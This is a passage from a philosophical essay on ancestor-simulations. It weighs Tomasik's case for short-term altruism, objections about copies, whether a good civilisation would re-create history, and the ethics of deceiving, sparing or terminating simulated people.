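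Some people will deny that the woman can take credit for what her copies do. Tomasik shows that the ratio stays the same if she thinks of herself as one person who doesn't know whether she is an original. With ten trillion re-creations for each original, she has about one chance in ten trillion of having a far future to influence. This divides the expected value of her far-future work by about ten trillion, the same factor by which counting her copies multiplies the value of her short-term help.

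She also doesn't have to think she is probably simulated, because even a 1% chance that re-creations are common gives her an enormous expected number of copies. Similarly, she can doubt that simulated people are conscious, as long as the chance that they are isn't tiny.

Long-running simulations are a bigger difficulty for Tomasik, since copies in them would have far futures of their own. He replies that there tend to be many short-lived computer programs and companies and a few long-lived ones, and he expects the same of simulations.

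Re-creations may also leave people out. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one visitor from the future can attend. If the visitor leaves to explore the city, the simulators might erase the other guests and create people on the street. In such a simulation, a donation to a distant country might help no one. Tomasik thinks this justifies giving only slightly more weight to people nearby. Believable friends and neighbours need friends and neighbours of their own, and it may be easiest to simulate everyone.

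Some ways of helping could also fail to reduce total suffering. If reducing the number of wild animals by 10% meant each simulation needed 10% less computing power, the simulators might run more simulations and create as much suffering as before. Making the slaughter of farm animals less cruel avoids this problem, because it hardly changes how much computing power a simulation needs.

The objection most relevant to the value of preservation is that many copies of a mind may matter little more than one. In a later version of the essay, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considers 1,000 copies of someone who is helping others. If the copies all count as one, short-term help does a thousandth as much good as it otherwise would. The value of far-future work falls by the same factor only if the minds it affects also have about 1,000 copies each, and a civilisation that wanted variety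 might avoid making that many.

Tomasik finds it intuitively wrong to discount copies. He adds that most re-creations would be near-copies, because different civilisations are unlikely to run simulations that match neuron for neuron. Anyone who discounts near-copies too may have to say that a horrible death is less bad if the victim has an identical twin who led a very similar life and died the same way. Tomasik concedes that people who accept such implications may not find his argument very convincing. But his argument would still hold under a discount that matters only at numbers as vast as MacAskill's 10³⁶, because 10²⁴ re-creations would still count almost in full.

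### Would a good civilisation re-create the past?

Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations might all come to think it wrong to run ancestor-simulations because of the suffering in them, though they would also have to stop every wealthy individual who disagreed. Or they might lose interest because they had nothing left to learn from history and had more efficient ways to enjoy themselves.

Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, roughly estimates a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress continues over the next century. If they do, he puts the chance that nobody runs them on a large scale at 25%, including 5% for a universal ban. Together these figures imply a 45% chance of large-scale use. But they cover simulations of any kind, most of which might be workplaces or games rather than re-creations. A best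 feasible future is also one in which people choose far better than we would normally predict.

A civilisation might also choose not to run simulations, to protect itself. If it can't rule out being simulated, it has to consider that running simulations could take so much computing power that its own simulators would shut it down. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that this kind of risk is a reason to doubt that creating simulations has positive expected value.

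Dainton doubts that moral scruples would prevent re-creations. Human history contains immense misery but also immense happiness, and most people are glad to have lived. The inhabitants of an ancestor-simulation would feel the same way, so Dainton wonders whether it might even be wrong not to create them. He adds that even if simulated lives were worth somewhat less than real ones, they could still be worth living.

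This may show that re-creating history is better than creating nothing. But a rich civilisation could use the same computers to run human lives without the plagues and famines, and so avoid repeating the suffering of the original victims. If 1% of the lives in history were bad on the whole, 10²⁴ re-creations would include 10²² bad lives, a hundred billion for every person who has ever lived.

Dainton gives more weight to the objection that re-creation involves deception. People in an ancestor-simulation believe they live on the original Earth, so whoever runs it deceives billions of people for thousands of subjective years. Future simulators might think the good of giving people existence outweighs this wrong, though Dainton accepts that they might not.

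He sees nothing wrong with people deceiving themselves for a short time. A tired worker in the 22nd century might choose to spend two days in the England of the Napoleonic Wars, believing throughout that he belongs there. No one has forced this delusion on him, but his earlier consent would be little comfort if he were badly wounded and couldn't remember that the pain would end within two days. Consent also can't justify re-creating whole lives, because the people who would live them don't exist beforehand to give it.

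### Leaving out the suffering, or telling the truth

A civilisation that wanted to re-create only good lives would find that they depend on bad ones. Suppose a woman was happily married to a man whose first wife died in childbirth. To re-create the marriage faithfully, the civilisation would have to simulate a husband who remembers that death.

Bostrom mentions two methods that might help. The first is to replace some people with "shadow-people", who behave convincingly but feel nothing. He isn't sure that a mindless system could behave exactly like a person, or that it would need much less computing power. If it worked, the first wife could die without suffering, but anyone who loved her would have loved something that felt nothing. The second is to skip painful periods and give people false memories of them. Bostrom raises this as a farfetched solution to the problem of evil, in which all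 memories of suffering are illusions. It would spare the first wife her labour, but her husband would still grieve whenever he remembered her.

It would be simpler to give up historical accuracy. The simulators could create a new couple who fall in love, quarrel and grow old together in a world where childbirth is safe. This would preserve the human kind of experience without repeating anyone's life, so little would be lost if that kind of experience is what matters. Accuracy matters more to researchers. Saad describes simulations that would run many variations of the 21st century to see how often nuclear war breaks out. If the inhabitants were conscious, each war would be a real catastrophe for them, so a good civilisation would have a strong reason to use unconscious models whenever these were accurate enough.

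Dainton notes that simulated people could be fully aware of their situation. Telling them that they live in a simulation would remove the deception, but it would also change their experience. A medieval farmer who knew that his village ran on a computer would no longer think about God, the harvest or death as medieval farmers did. People like us might change less. Bostrom thinks we should go on making plans much as before even if we became convinced we were simulated, and we would still have our friends and our work.

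If good civilisations tell the people they create that they are simulated, then the fact that no one has told us is some evidence that either we are originals or our simulators are less scrupulous. The suffering around us is evidence for the same conclusion. We would then have information about which group we belong to, so we could no longer decide how likely we are to be simulated just by counting simulated and original people. The future could contain 10²⁴ human-like lives, with hardly any of those people wrongly believing that they live in the early 21st century.

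A good civilisation also wouldn't switch people off when their part of history was over. Tomasik's argument depends on most re-creations being short, but ending one in the middle of its inhabitants' lives would kill them all. If the simulators instead invited everyone into the wider world, a re-created person might live through one century of human history and then spend thousands of centuries outside it.
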